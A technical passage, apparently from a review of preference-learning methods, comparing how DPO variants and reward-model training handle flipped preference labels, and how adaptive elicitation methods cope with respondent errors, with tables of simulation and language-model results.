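The corrections already had a large lead without added flips. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the original labels, but it could also be because a correction widens the fitted gaps. In DPO, wider gaps move the language model further from its reference version, much as a weaker drift penalty would. The paper used a fixed penalty of β = 0.1 for conversations and a much stronger one of β = 0.5 for summaries. For Llama without added flips, rDPO raised the win rate from 72.2% to 85.9% on summaries but only from 85.4%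 to 88.0% on conversations. IPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't correct for flips, reached 86.5% on the same summaries.

The results for reward models also fit this explanation. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 20 responses, and widening all gaps by the same factor doesn't change which response is picked. The unbiased loss raised the average win rate by only 0.2 points for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen, compared with 13.3 and 8.6 points in the DPO experiments. The noise-aware loss still raised it by 3.9 and 6.2 points, so it seems to have improved the ranking as well. Training DPO with several values of β would help separate the two effects.

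On UltraFeedback without added flips, UDPO raised the win rate from 65.4% to 74.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.3% to 60.6% for Qwen3 8B. This is the most realistic of the tests, but nobody knows how many of UltraFeedback's labels are wrong.

The noise-aware loss in these tests was more like the sigmoid loss than its derivation suggests. Wang and colleagues tried a = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which assume flip rates of 29%, 38% and 44%. As a approaches 1, the loss approaches a multiple of the sigmoid loss, and at a = 0.8 it is within 12% of such a multiple. The two papers therefore provide evidence for nearly the same loss function, although one presents it as a correction for a particular flip rate and the other as a way to do without that rate.

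### Giving the method the right answer

In many of these experiments, the researcher chooses the flip rate and then tells the method what it is. Nishimori and colleagues gave cDPO and rDPO the exact rate. Luo and colleagues did the same when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on UltraFeedback with three seeds. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, where 50% means equally good:

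| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO with the true rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO with the true rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

This test is useful for checking the formulas. It confirms that smoothing can do worse than no correction, and that the unbiased loss undoes only part of the damage from the flips even when given the exact rate. But it is circular as evidence about human data, because the noise has exactly the form the method assumes and the experimenter supplies the flip rate, which is the only unknown. Methods that correct individual answers without being given the rate did better in the same test.

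The supplied rate also covers only the added flips, so at best the method would give the same result as fitting to the original labels, including their mistakes.

In Luo and colleagues' simulations, where the true weights are known, the unbiased loss lowered the relative error of the fitted weights from 0.63 to 0.41, averaged over flip rates of 10% to 40%, and the noise-aware likelihood lowered it to 0.39. The angle between the fitted and true weights stayed at 22 degrees with the unbiased loss and fell to 21 degrees with the noise-aware likelihood. Almost all of the improvement was in the length of the weight vector, so the ranking of the options hardly improved.

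### Misjudging the rate

With real data, someone has to choose ε. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values from 0.1 to 0.4 on HH-RLHF and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. Accuracy is a weak guide, though, because ε mainly affects the size of the gaps. For a single pair, no amount of data can determine ε, because a recorded share of 63.9% fits a gap of 0.57 without flips as well as a gap of 1 with 20% flips.

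Published rules of thumb for ε disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise, while Wang and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 40%. Even within the first range, the choice of ε can nearly double the corrected gap. If people choose A over B 75% of the time, the corrected gap is 1.25 at ε = 0.05 and 2.40 at ε = 0.2.

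The next table shows what the noise-aware and unbiased losses would recover with unlimited data if the true flip rate is 20%:

| True gap | Assumed rate 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.71 | Infinite |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 3.00 | Infinite | Infinite |

Assuming too low a flip rate corrects only part of the shrinkage, while assuming too high a rate exaggerates the gaps. The gaps become infinite once the recorded share reaches the highest value that the assumed rate allows, which can easily happen in small datasets. The reader from the first section chose summary A over C in 12 of 15 comparisons, or 80%. If a researcher assumed 20% flips in her unaltered answers, the gap estimated from that pair alone would rise from 1.39 to infinity.

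In simulations by Luo and colleagues, methods that assumed some flips did worse than ordinary logistic regression on labels without any. The noise-aware likelihood had a relative error of 0.31 and the unbiased loss 0.45, compared with 0.16 for logistic regression.

Misjudging the rate is less harmful when the correction is linear. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects noisy rewards in reinforcement learning, where each response gets its own reward, by subtracting an estimated flip rate and dividing by a constant. An error in the estimated rates only rescales a term in the training objective. If the true rate is 20% in both directions and the estimate is 10%, the scaling factor is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the same mistake shrinks a score gap of 3 by 45% but a gap of 0.5 by only 26%, so it also changes the ratio between the gaps.

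Wang and colleagues prove that overstating the rate does not harm their loss, and they recommend a = 0.8 for a rescaled version of it. Their proof assumes that the better response would win every clean comparison. The correct gap between the two responses is then infinite, and correcting too much gives the same answer. If clean choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, overstating the rate still leaves the better option of each pair ahead but exaggerates the gap. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to pick the best response, but not to a researcher measuring how much more people value one option than another.

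By the same argument, a single, sufficiently high flip rate can account for noise that varies between comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF by concentrating flips on pairs of responses that a reward model scored similarly. At an average flip rate of 40%, Qwen's win rate was 56.4% with DPO, 63.7% with rDPO and 68.0% with UDPO. UDPO's win rate was 73.0% when flips were uniform at the same average rate.

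## Finding the individual answers that were flipped

A loss based on one overall flip rate corrects the gaps on average, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Other methods judge each comparison separately, so that training can ignore a suspect answer or reverse it. RIME, the filter from the robot experiments, is one of these methods.

Injected flips are well suited to testing these methods because the researcher knows which answers were flipped, whereas nobody has a list of the natural errors in a dataset. When Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning real preference datasets in *Clean First, Align Later*, they could score the language models trained on the cleaned data but couldn't count the wrong labels each method had found or missed.

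With the list, a researcher can calculate three numbers:

- The detection rate is the share of flipped answers that the method flags.
- The false flag rate is the share of unflipped answers that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

Suppose a researcher flips 100 of 1,000 answers, and a method flags 80 of these and 90 others. The detection rate is 80% and the false flag rate is 10%, but precision is only 47% because there are nine times as many unflipped answers as flipped ones. Flagging answers at random would give a precision equal to the flip rate, 10% here.

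### What a single answer can reveal

Even a researcher who knew the true utility gap d couldn't find every flip. An unflipped answer favours the better option with probability σ(|d|), and a flipped answer favours the worse option with the same probability. If a flip is as likely as not, the best rule is to flag every answer that favours the worse option. This rule fails whenever the person's own choice went to the worse option before any flip, so

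smallest possible error = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Luo and colleagues prove that no other rule does better. The error is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3.

When flips are rarer, most answers that favour the worse option at small gaps are ordinary Bradley-Terry surprises. The last two columns show the precision of flagging all such answers:

| True gap | Smallest error, flip as likely as not | Precision at ε = 0.1 | Precision at ε = 0.2 |
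|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 12% | 23% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 45% | 65% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 69% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 94% | 97% |

Precision exceeds 50% only when the gap is above ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 at ε = 0.1 and 1.39 at ε = 0.2. At smaller gaps, flagging nothing leads to fewer mistakes.

Finding every flip in a dataset is harder still, because a single mistake makes the whole set wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that it is possible if every gap is somewhat larger than the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is 9.9 for 20,000 comparisons. At a gap of 9.9, a person would choose the worse option about once in 20,000 answers. If a fixed share of the gaps stays below some limit and each answer is as likely to be flipped as not, the chance of identifying exactly the right set approaches zero as the dataset grows.

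Asking the same question again helps if the cause of the flip persists, such as a form that shows the two options under the wrong labels. If the flip was a single slip, new answers can't reveal that, but they can outvote it. At a gap of 1, taking the majority of nine answers reduces the error from 27% to 6.5%.

### Methods that judge each comparison

In practice the gaps are unknown, so a method has to estimate them from the same data that contain the flips. Luo and colleagues compare their own method, RW-DPO, with several others:

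| Method | What it estimates | Treatment of a suspect answer | What its theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | Nothing, uses a given overall flip rate | Corrects the loss on average | A bound on the error if the flip rate is right |
| ROPO | A weight per comparison | Reduces its weight or discards it | The algorithm converges |
| R3M | A shift in the gap per comparison | Attributes the contradiction to the shift | Accurate if the share of flips shrinks towards zero |
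| FA-DPO | A flip probability from observable features | Reverses it if the probability is above 50% | Accurate if the model of the flips is right |
| PLC-DPO | Probabilities of clean, flipped and tied | Mixes the recorded and reversed answers | None |
| RW-DPO | A weight per comparison | Reduces its weight and can reverse it | Finds flips with large gaps in a simplified model |

### Reliability weights

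RW-DPO, published in October 2026, gives every comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. If z is the model's utility gap in favour of the recorded choice, then

P(recorded choice) = wσ(z) + (1 − w)σ(−z)

This is the noise-aware likelihood with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for each comparison. At w = 1, training treats the answer as ordinary DPO does. At w = ½, the answer's probability is one half whatever the model predicts, so the answer has no influence. At w = 0, training treats the answer as flipped.

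Without a restriction, RW-DPO could discount every contradiction by lowering the weights to 0. It therefore adds a penalty that is zero at w = 1, rises as the weight falls, and then levels off. Most answers keep their full weight, but a strong enough contradiction can still outweigh the fixed penalty for reversing an answer.

The method alternates between updating the weights and training the model:

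1. Train with ordinary DPO, with all weights at 1.
2. Divide each gap by a measure of how widely the gaps are spread. Gaps grow during training, so a fixed threshold on the raw gaps would flag more and more answers.
3. Set w = 1 wherever the model agrees with the answer or contradicts it only mildly. Lower the other weights according to the strength of the contradiction.
4. Continue training with the new weights, and repeat from step 2.

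For an answer that the model contradicts, the update in step 3 is

w = min(1, k(1 + t) / (2t(1 + k))), with t = tanh(|z|/2)

where z is now the rescaled gap and k is the slope of the penalty at the current weight. The slope falls along with the weight, so an answer that has lost weight can lose more in the next round. Once k reaches zero, the weight drops to 0.

One setting determines how strong a contradiction must be before the weight falls, and another sets the weight at which the penalty levels off. With these set to 1 and 0.3, an answer with a rescaled gap of −0.8 keeps its full weight. At −1.5, repeated updates lower the weight to 0.81 and eventually to 0.71. Below −1.87, the weight eventually falls to 0.

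For language models, Luo and colleagues chose settings that keep every answer's weight at about 0.54 or above, so RW-DPO can remove nearly all of a suspect answer's influence but can't reverse the answer.

Their theory covers utilities that are weighted sums of fixed features. It shows that RW-DPO recovers the direction of the weights and finds the flips with large gaps, even when a constant share of answers is flipped. This requires gaps that grow faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons and an initial fit that points in nearly the right direction. Flips that depend on the features can tilt the initial fit, and RW-DPO may then stay close to the wrong direction. The theorems also don't cover the settings used for language models.

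### Clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, assigns each comparison probabilities of being clean, flipped or tied. It first rescales the model's gap by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. If z is the result, the three probabilities are proportional to

- exp(z/0.55) for clean,
- exp(−z/0.55) for flipped,
- exp(−|z|/1.15) for tied,

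each multiplied by a fixed starting weight. The numbers are the paper's main settings. With equal starting weights, a comparison at z = −1 is 91% flipped, 6% tied and 2% clean.

These proportions set the weights of three losses: the ordinary loss, the loss for the opposite answer, and a loss that is lowest when the two options have equal utility. PLC-DPO then blends this mixture with the ordinary DPO loss, giving the mixture more weight when one of the three states clearly dominates. In the example, about 70% of the total weight goes to the reversed answer. The first 7% of training uses DPO alone because early gaps are unreliable.

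Subtracting the average has the questionable side effect that PLC-DPO can treat an answer as probably flipped even when the model rates the recorded choice higher. Suppose the average gap in favour of the recorded choice is 1, with a standard deviation of 1. A comparison with a gap of 0.5 then has z = −0.5, and with equal starting weights PLC-DPO gives it a 70% probability of being flipped. RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average, so it never lowers the weight of an answer with a positive gap.

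### Tests with known utilities

Luo and colleagues tested both methods in the simulations described earlier. The table shows the relative error of the fitted weights when flips were random, averaged over 12 settings with 100 simulated datasets each:

| Flip rate | Ordinary fit | Noise-aware likelihood | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.162 | 0.311 | 0.250 | 0.178 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.227 |
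| 20% | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.285 |
| 30% | 0.728 | 0.404 | 0.424 | 0.398 |
| 40% | 0.872 | 0.634 | 0.630 | 0.612 |

Averaged over the four flip rates above zero, the error was 0.381 for RW-DPO and 0.632 for the ordinary fit. The noise-aware likelihood, which uses a single flip rate for all comparisons, did almost as well as RW-DPO, with an error of 0.385, so judging each answer separately added very little when the flips were random. The clearest advantage of RW-DPO is that it did little harm when there were no flips.

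Judging answers individually also did little to correct the direction of the fitted weights when flips depended on a skewed feature. The average angle between the fitted and true weights was 34 degrees for the ordinary fit and 32 degrees for RW-DPO.

These results may be better than a developer would get in practice, because every method's settings were tuned on a separate set of comparisons with clean labels. A real dataset has no such set unless someone checks the answers by hand.

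Finding flips is easier when they affect only easy questions, as with a careless click. In another simulation, Luo and colleagues flipped 5% or 10% of the answers, choosing only comparisons with a true gap of at least 3.5:

| Method | Detection rate | False flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the worst-fitting answers | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| A separate shift for each comparison | 99% | 34.5% | 19% |
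| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15.1% | 35% |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |

PLC-DPO found nearly every flip but also flagged many correct answers. It doesn't make a yes-or-no decision about each comparison, so Luo and colleagues counted one as flagged when "flipped" was its most probable state. The simple method in the first row, which drops a fixed share of the answers, those that fit worst, detected about as many flips as RW-DPO with slightly better precision. But it did badly when there were no flips, with a relative error of 0.722 at a flip rate of zero in the simulation with random flips.

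RW-DPO detected flips more reliably when the gaps were larger, as the detection limit would suggest. Its detection rate was 70% when flips could affect any comparison with a gap of at least 1.5, and 98% when the minimum gap was 4.5. With settings that favour reversal, it reversed between 27% and 85% of the flips over the same range of minimum gaps, and at least 98% of these reversals were correct.

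### Results on a language model

The flips were much harder to find in real text. In the UltraFeedback experiment described earlier, Luo and colleagues trained on about 20,000 comparisons, going through the data twice. A reward model from the Skywork series judged the responses to 2,000 prompts against those of the clean-label DPO model. The last three columns describe RW-DPO's flags:

| Flip rate | DPO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate | Detection rate | False flag rate | Precision |
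|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | – | – | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO stayed ahead of the model trained on clean labels at every flip rate, but DPO did not. Differences of a point or two between PLC-DPO and RW-DPO mean little, since the standard deviation over three seeds was as high as 2.9 points.

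RW-DPO missed about 70% of the flips, so finding flips can explain only part of its lead over DPO. At a flip rate of 20%, ignoring every flagged answer would leave 16% flips among the rest. Judging by DPO's results at flip rates of 10% and 20%, this would raise its win rate from 41.7% to about 43%, far below RW-DPO's 53.7%. The flagged answers may be unusually harmful, since DPO gives most weight to answers that strongly contradict the model, but the remaining difference is large.

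Luo and colleagues recalculated PLC-DPO's corrections from the finished model and found that they fell on flipped and unflipped answers at almost exactly the same rate. At a flip rate of 20%, flipped answers received 20% of PLC-DPO's total correction, the share expected by chance, compared with 43% of RW-DPO's. The two methods still had nearly equal win rates.

Cho and colleagues found a clearer signal in their own test with 20% random flips, when they averaged PLC-DPO's flip probabilities over the course of training. A randomly chosen flipped comparison had a higher average probability than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two results may differ because the finished model had partly learned the flipped labels and its predictions no longer contradicted them.

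The signal disappeared when Cho and colleagues placed the flips on hard pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, a flipped comparison looked more suspicious than an unflipped one 49% of the time. At 5%, it did so only 29% of the time, so flipped comparisons usually looked less suspicious. Perhaps flipping a hard pair sometimes corrected a label that was already wrong.

### Why training on flipped labels can beat clean labels

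RW-DPO and PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on the original labels, even when no flips were added. Undoing every added flip would only restore those labels, so some of the two methods' advantage must come from something else.

The original labels may contain errors, which these methods could also correct. Cho and colleagues trained PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback without adding flips, and its win rate averaged 59.0% over four benchmarks. When they removed the flipped state from the method, the average fell to 51.6%, so reversing some of the original answers seems to have helped. PLC-DPO's flip probabilities also predicted which labels conflicted with a separate reward model.

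However, that reward model came from the same Skywork series as the judge, so an apparent correction may just move the language model towards answers this judge scores highly. Cho and colleagues checked part of their results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. For a model with 7 billion parameters, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO on one benchmark was 57% with Claude and 61% with the Skywork judge. On another benchmark, it was 61% with Claude and 77% with the Skywork judge. PLC-DPO therefore kept a lead with the independent judge, but a smaller one. The comparison isn't exact, because Claude judged only 200 of the 805 prompts in the first benchmark.

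The clean-label model may also have been a weak opponent. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, that opponent was trained for two passes over the data and scores 50% against itself by definition. After one pass, DPO on clean labels scored 37.8% against it, so clean-label DPO was still improving quickly. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO scored 48.5% and 48.8% after one pass. Part of their advantage may be that they train faster, and clean-label DPO might catch up in a longer run. Larger gaps alone don't explain the faster training, since a version of DPO that only rescaled the gaps averaged 51.2% in Cho and colleagues' test.

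RW-DPO and PLC-DPO also resisted flips only in the second pass. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 48.8% without flips to 31.6% at a flip rate of 30%, and PLC-DPO's fell from 48.5% to 32.6%. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the methods need a trained model, whose gaps make suspect answers easier to identify. They used a different threshold for RW-DPO in the one-pass runs, so its one-pass and two-pass results aren't fully comparable.

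Both methods look worse when measured by accuracy on the original labels. At a flip rate of 30%, RW-DPO ranked 61.2% of held-out pairs correctly and PLC-DPO 61.0%, compared with 65.3% for ordinary DPO. RW-DPO's accuracy was 65.1% without added flips, so it fell by four points while the win rate rose by two. Label smoothing had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, and the lowest win rate. Natural errors in the test labels can't explain RW-DPO's decline, because the test labels were the same at every flip rate. The win rates show that the judge preferred the resulting text, but not that the method recovered the original preferences.

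PLC-DPO's lead also depends on the dataset. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, its average win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 60.5%. The average was 60.7% for UltraFeedback and 74.3% for HH-Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with rewritten preferred responses, but only 50.6% and 50.2% for the other two datasets. The runner-up, at 55.5%, is labeled rDPO, but Cho and colleagues cite a paper on length bias for it, so it may not be the unbiased loss that others call rDPO.

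PLC-DPO can also help without finding a flip when the data contains ties. In the experiment with equally rated responses, its lead over DPO grew from 8.3 points without added ties to 18.5 points at a tie rate of 30%.

### Predicting flips from features

A method can also predict flips from properties of the responses. *When Human Preferences Flip*, presented at AAAI in 2026, proposes Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which estimates a flip probability for each comparison from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the model's own rewards. For each property, it uses the average over the two responses and the size of the difference between them.

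A logistic regression estimates each answer's flip probability from these features, and the noise-aware loss uses that probability in place of a single ε. Training alternates between the regression and the language model. If the estimated probability exceeds 50%, training pushes the language model towards the opposite of the recorded answer.

FA-DPO can learn that mistakes are more common when the two responses differ greatly in length, but it can't directly represent a habit of choosing the longer one. Its features are the same when the responses swap places, so they don't show which one was chosen.

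To test the method, the researchers first removed UltraFeedback pairs whose ratings differed by 0.5 points or less. They then created a random logistic model of the same features and flipped every comparison to which it gave a probability of at least 80%, adjusting the model to produce the desired flip rate. FA-DPO saw only the length features, so it didn't know the full rule. The results for Pythia, a language model with 1 billion parameters, were:

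| Flip rate | DPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 56.4% | 66.9% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |

The win rates are measured against the model before preference training. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, FA-DPO's accuracy at a flip rate of 40% was 78.9%, also far above DPO's 65.0%.

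These flips were unusually easy to predict. The threshold reversed every comparison in one region of the feature space and none outside it, so a method that located the boundary could undo nearly all of them. If every comparison had the same chance of being flipped, the features would carry no information about which ones were, and FA-DPO could at best estimate a single flip rate for all of them. The experiment shows that features help when errors follow them closely, but it doesn't test how closely human errors follow such features.

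In this experiment too, win rate and accuracy measured different things. As the flip rate rose from 20% to 40%, DPO's accuracy fell almost to chance while its win rate rose by eight points.

### Removing or reversing suspect answers

Reversing a flagged answer keeps information about the comparison that removing the answer would lose. But reversal also turns every false flag into a new error, so it reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the flags are correct.

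RW-DPO's flags on the language model didn't meet this condition. At a flip rate of 20%, 1,000 comparisons contain 200 flips. RW-DPO would flag about 61 of them, along with 91 correct answers. Reversing all flagged answers would leave 200 − 61 + 91 = 230 wrong labels, more than before. Removing them would leave 139 wrong labels among 848 comparisons, or 16%. A method that can't reverse labels is therefore sensible when precision is this low.

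Yeh and Li found a similar pattern with natural errors in their benchmark. They cleaned four datasets, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each version using DPO, and scored its responses with a reward model not used in the cleaning. Five of the methods for identifying suspect answers had two variants, one that removed those answers and one that reversed them. Removing them led to a higher average reward than reversing them in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

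The most successful method asked six public reward models to vote on each label and flagged it if more than half disagreed. These were the average rewards:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect answers removed | Suspect answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

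Removing flagged labels wasn't always better than reversing them. When all six reward models had to disagree with a label before it was flagged, reversal gave the higher reward on HH-RLHF, 6.84 versus 6.28. Requiring a unanimous vote should produce fewer false flags, which would favour reversal, but the same rule did badly on PKU-SafeRLHF whether labels were removed or reversed.

Low precision is only one reason removal usually worked better. Yeh and Li examined 50 flagged comparisons from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. In such cases, or when both responses are harmful, a model learns nothing useful from either order of the responses. Injected flips leave the prompts and responses unchanged, so an experiment with flips alone would make reversal look more useful than it is on real data.

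Removing answers can also reduce performance. In one method, Yeh and Li removed the comparisons in which reward models trained on the same data scored the chosen response below the rejected one, or above it by the smallest margins. On UltraFeedback, the average reward fell from 4.11 without cleaning to 3.99 when they removed 10% of the data and 3.73 when they removed 40%. Some of the removed comparisons were probably close calls with correct labels. Clear-cut comparisons can't replace the information these contain about small differences.

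## Tests with few questions and a simulated respondent

Most of the methods so far learn from thousands of comparisons. In marketing, decision support and research on moral judgement, researchers often want the utility function of one person, who will answer a few dozen questions at most. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) simulated online product surveys with eight questions per respondent. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) needed about 40 questions per person to learn how people weigh six goals of heart transplant policy, such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list.

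### Why one wrong answer matters more

With so few answers, errors don't average out. At a flip rate of 10%, a respondent who answers ten questions has a 35% chance of no flips, a 39% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The answers also overlap little, so if the only answer about a particular trade-off is flipped, no other answer can offset the error.

Some methods make errors worse by treating every answer as a hard constraint. Suppose an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights. The answer "A over B" then rules out all weights that give B the higher utility. The remaining weights form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and each new answer cuts off another part of it.

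If every answer is right, the region of possible weights shrinks towards the true weights. A wrong answer cuts off the part that contains them, and later answers can only shrink what is left. As Toubia and colleagues point out, the estimate can then never reach the true weights, and the closest it can get is the border of the wrong region. Early errors do the most damage because each question is chosen to cut the region roughly in half, so earlier answers remove more of it.

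Such a method can also hide the error, because it chooses questions that split the remaining region, so either answer is compatible with some of the remaining weights. It never repeats a question that it treats as settled, so no contradiction appears.

### One flipped answer under two assumptions

Suppose a reader gives accuracy a weight of w and brevity a weight of 1 − w, where w is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The four values start out equally likely, and the true value is 0.6. One question asks her to choose between a summary that is one unit more accurate and one that is one unit briefer, so she prefers the accurate one if w is above 0.5. Questions with other trade-offs test whether w is above 0.3 or 0.7. She always prefers the option with the higher utility, but a flip reverses her first recorded answer.

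Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by the chance of the recorded answer under that value, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. A model that assumes no errors multiplies by 1 or 0. A model that allows 10% errors multiplies by 0.9 or 0.1. The table shows the probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, in that order:

| Recorded answer | No errors assumed | 10% errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
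| None yet | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| 1. Below 0.5 (flipped) | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 45%, 45%, 5%, 5% |
| 2. Above 0.3 | 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 8%, 75%, 8%, 8% |
| 3. Above 0.5 | No value fits | 4%, 32%, 32%, 32% |
| 4. Below 0.7 | No value fits | 5%, 45%, 45%, 5% |
| 5. Above 0.5 | No value fits | 1%, 9%, 81%, 9% |

After two answers, the first model assigns all probability to the wrong value, and a method that relied on it would stop asking questions. The second model also assigns the wrong value the highest probability, but it keeps the true one at 8%, and three more correct answers raise this to 81%. This recovery depends on asking about 0.5 again. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) uses the same kind of update, which raises or lowers the weight of each hypothesis instead of eliminating any.

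Toubia and colleagues extended this idea to continuous weights. When a question with two options splits the remaining possibilities in half, an answer with error rate ε has the same effect as one that is a valid constraint with probability 1 − 2ε and a coin toss otherwise. In the table, for example, the 45% after the first answer is 80% of 50% plus 20% of 25%. Their estimate therefore averages over every possible subset of answers to believe, of which there are 1,024 for ten answers.

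They tested it on four simulated populations whose answers had logistic errors, although the method assumed a constant error rate. With questions chosen by the hard-constraint method, the typical error in the fitted weights was 0.68 to 0.88 times the average size of a weight. Allowing for response errors when estimating the weights reduced this to between 0.61 and 0.71, and also allowing for them when choosing the questions made almost no further difference. Pooling information across respondents helped more, reducing the error to between 0.44 and 0.63 for the same questions, presumably because other people's answers supply some of the missing redundancy.

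*Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* also reports that the hard-constraint method performs worse at high error rates. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes a compromise by Bertsimas and O'Hair, who keep the constraints but allow a limited number of past answers to be wrong.

If the chance of an error depends on the gap between two options, an error also gives information about the size of the gap. Suppose A is better than B by either 0.5 or 2, and both gaps are equally likely. A perfect respondent chooses A either way, so the choice reveals nothing about the gap. A Bradley-Terry respondent chooses B 38% of the time at the smaller gap and 12% at the larger, so one choice of B raises the probability of the smaller gap from 50% to 76%. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning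 from Multiple Teachers* that, for this reason, asking a more error-prone person is often more informative, provided the error level is known.

### A simulated respondent who ranks options with cards

In the deck-of-cards method, a person ranks a few options and places blank cards between neighbours, with more cards for a larger gap. Earlier versions treat the ranking as a hard constraint. Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, replace the constraint with a probability for every possible answer:

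P(recorded order with e cards) = σ(z − θ_e) − σ(z − θ_{e+1})

Here z is the utility gap in favour of the higher-ranked neighbour. The thresholds θ run from zero to infinity and describe how this person converts gaps into cards. With no cards allowed, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

To test it, Grillo and Zappalà built a simulated respondent:

1. Give each option random scores on several criteria.
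2. Draw a random weight and a random curve for each criterion, which together determine every option's utility on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. In each session, show the respondent three to five randomly chosen options.
4. Multiply their utilities by five, add a separate Gaussian shock to each, and rank the options by the result.
5. Between neighbours, place as many cards as the noisy gap rounded to a whole number, up to five.

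Each session uses one new set of shocks, so answers within a session always form a consistent ranking, but answers from different sessions can contradict each other. The fitted utility functions consist of straight segments, so they never match the true curves exactly.

The experiment varied five factors: the total number of options (10, 20, 35 or 50), the number of criteria (3, 5, 7 or 9), the number of sessions (1, 3, 5 or 10), the number of options per session (3, 4 or 5) and the level of inconsistency (four levels). This gives 768 configurations with 20 runs each. The results for one, three and five sessions come from the beginnings of the ten-session runs, so the experiment contains 3,840 separate respondents instead of 15,360. Ten sessions provide only 20 to 40 gaps between neighbouring options.

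### Why 50% inconsistency isn't a 50% flip rate

The four noise levels, 0%, 15%, 35% and 50%, are the shares of random pairs that would get a different number of cards than the true utilities imply. Grillo and Zappalà adjusted the size of the shocks to reach each level. Most of these changes in card count leave the order intact.

For example, if the utilities of two options differ by 0.28, multiplying by five gives a gap of 1.4, which rounds to one card. If the shocks give this gap a standard deviation of 1, the recorded answer is something other than one card in the right direction 64% of the time, but the order reverses only 8% of the time.

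| Nominal inconsistency | Reversed pairs | Reversed neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| 35% | 15.4% | 23.6% |
| 50% | 21.5% | 29.7% |

The second column counts all pairs within each session's ranking. Neighbours are closer in utility than other pairs, so shocks reverse them more often. The last column better reflects the noise in the method's input, because the method's likelihood uses only the gaps between neighbours.

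The share of reversed pairs also rose with longer rankings, from 18.7% with three options per session to 24.5% with five, because the average distance between neighbouring options fell from 0.120 to 0.090.

### Accuracy with more errors and more sessions

Grillo and Zappalà used two ways of fitting. One finds the single most probable utility function, and the other draws 200 functions from the posterior, the distribution of plausible functions given the answers. They scored both with three measures:

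- Exact-rank accuracy is the share of options that a fitted function puts at their true rank.
- Pair accuracy is the share of pairs that it orders correctly.
- Best-option accuracy is how often it ranks the truly best option first.

Each measure for the posterior is an average over the 200 functions. Random rankings would score about 5%, 50% and 5%, averaged over the four numbers of options.

All three measures fell almost linearly as inconsistency rose. Between 0% and 50% nominal inconsistency, the single function's exact-rank accuracy fell from 25.2% to 17.4%, and its pair accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. The posterior's exact-rank accuracy fell from 20.3% to 14.9%, and its best-option accuracy fell from about 47% without errors to an average of about 43% over the three levels with errors.

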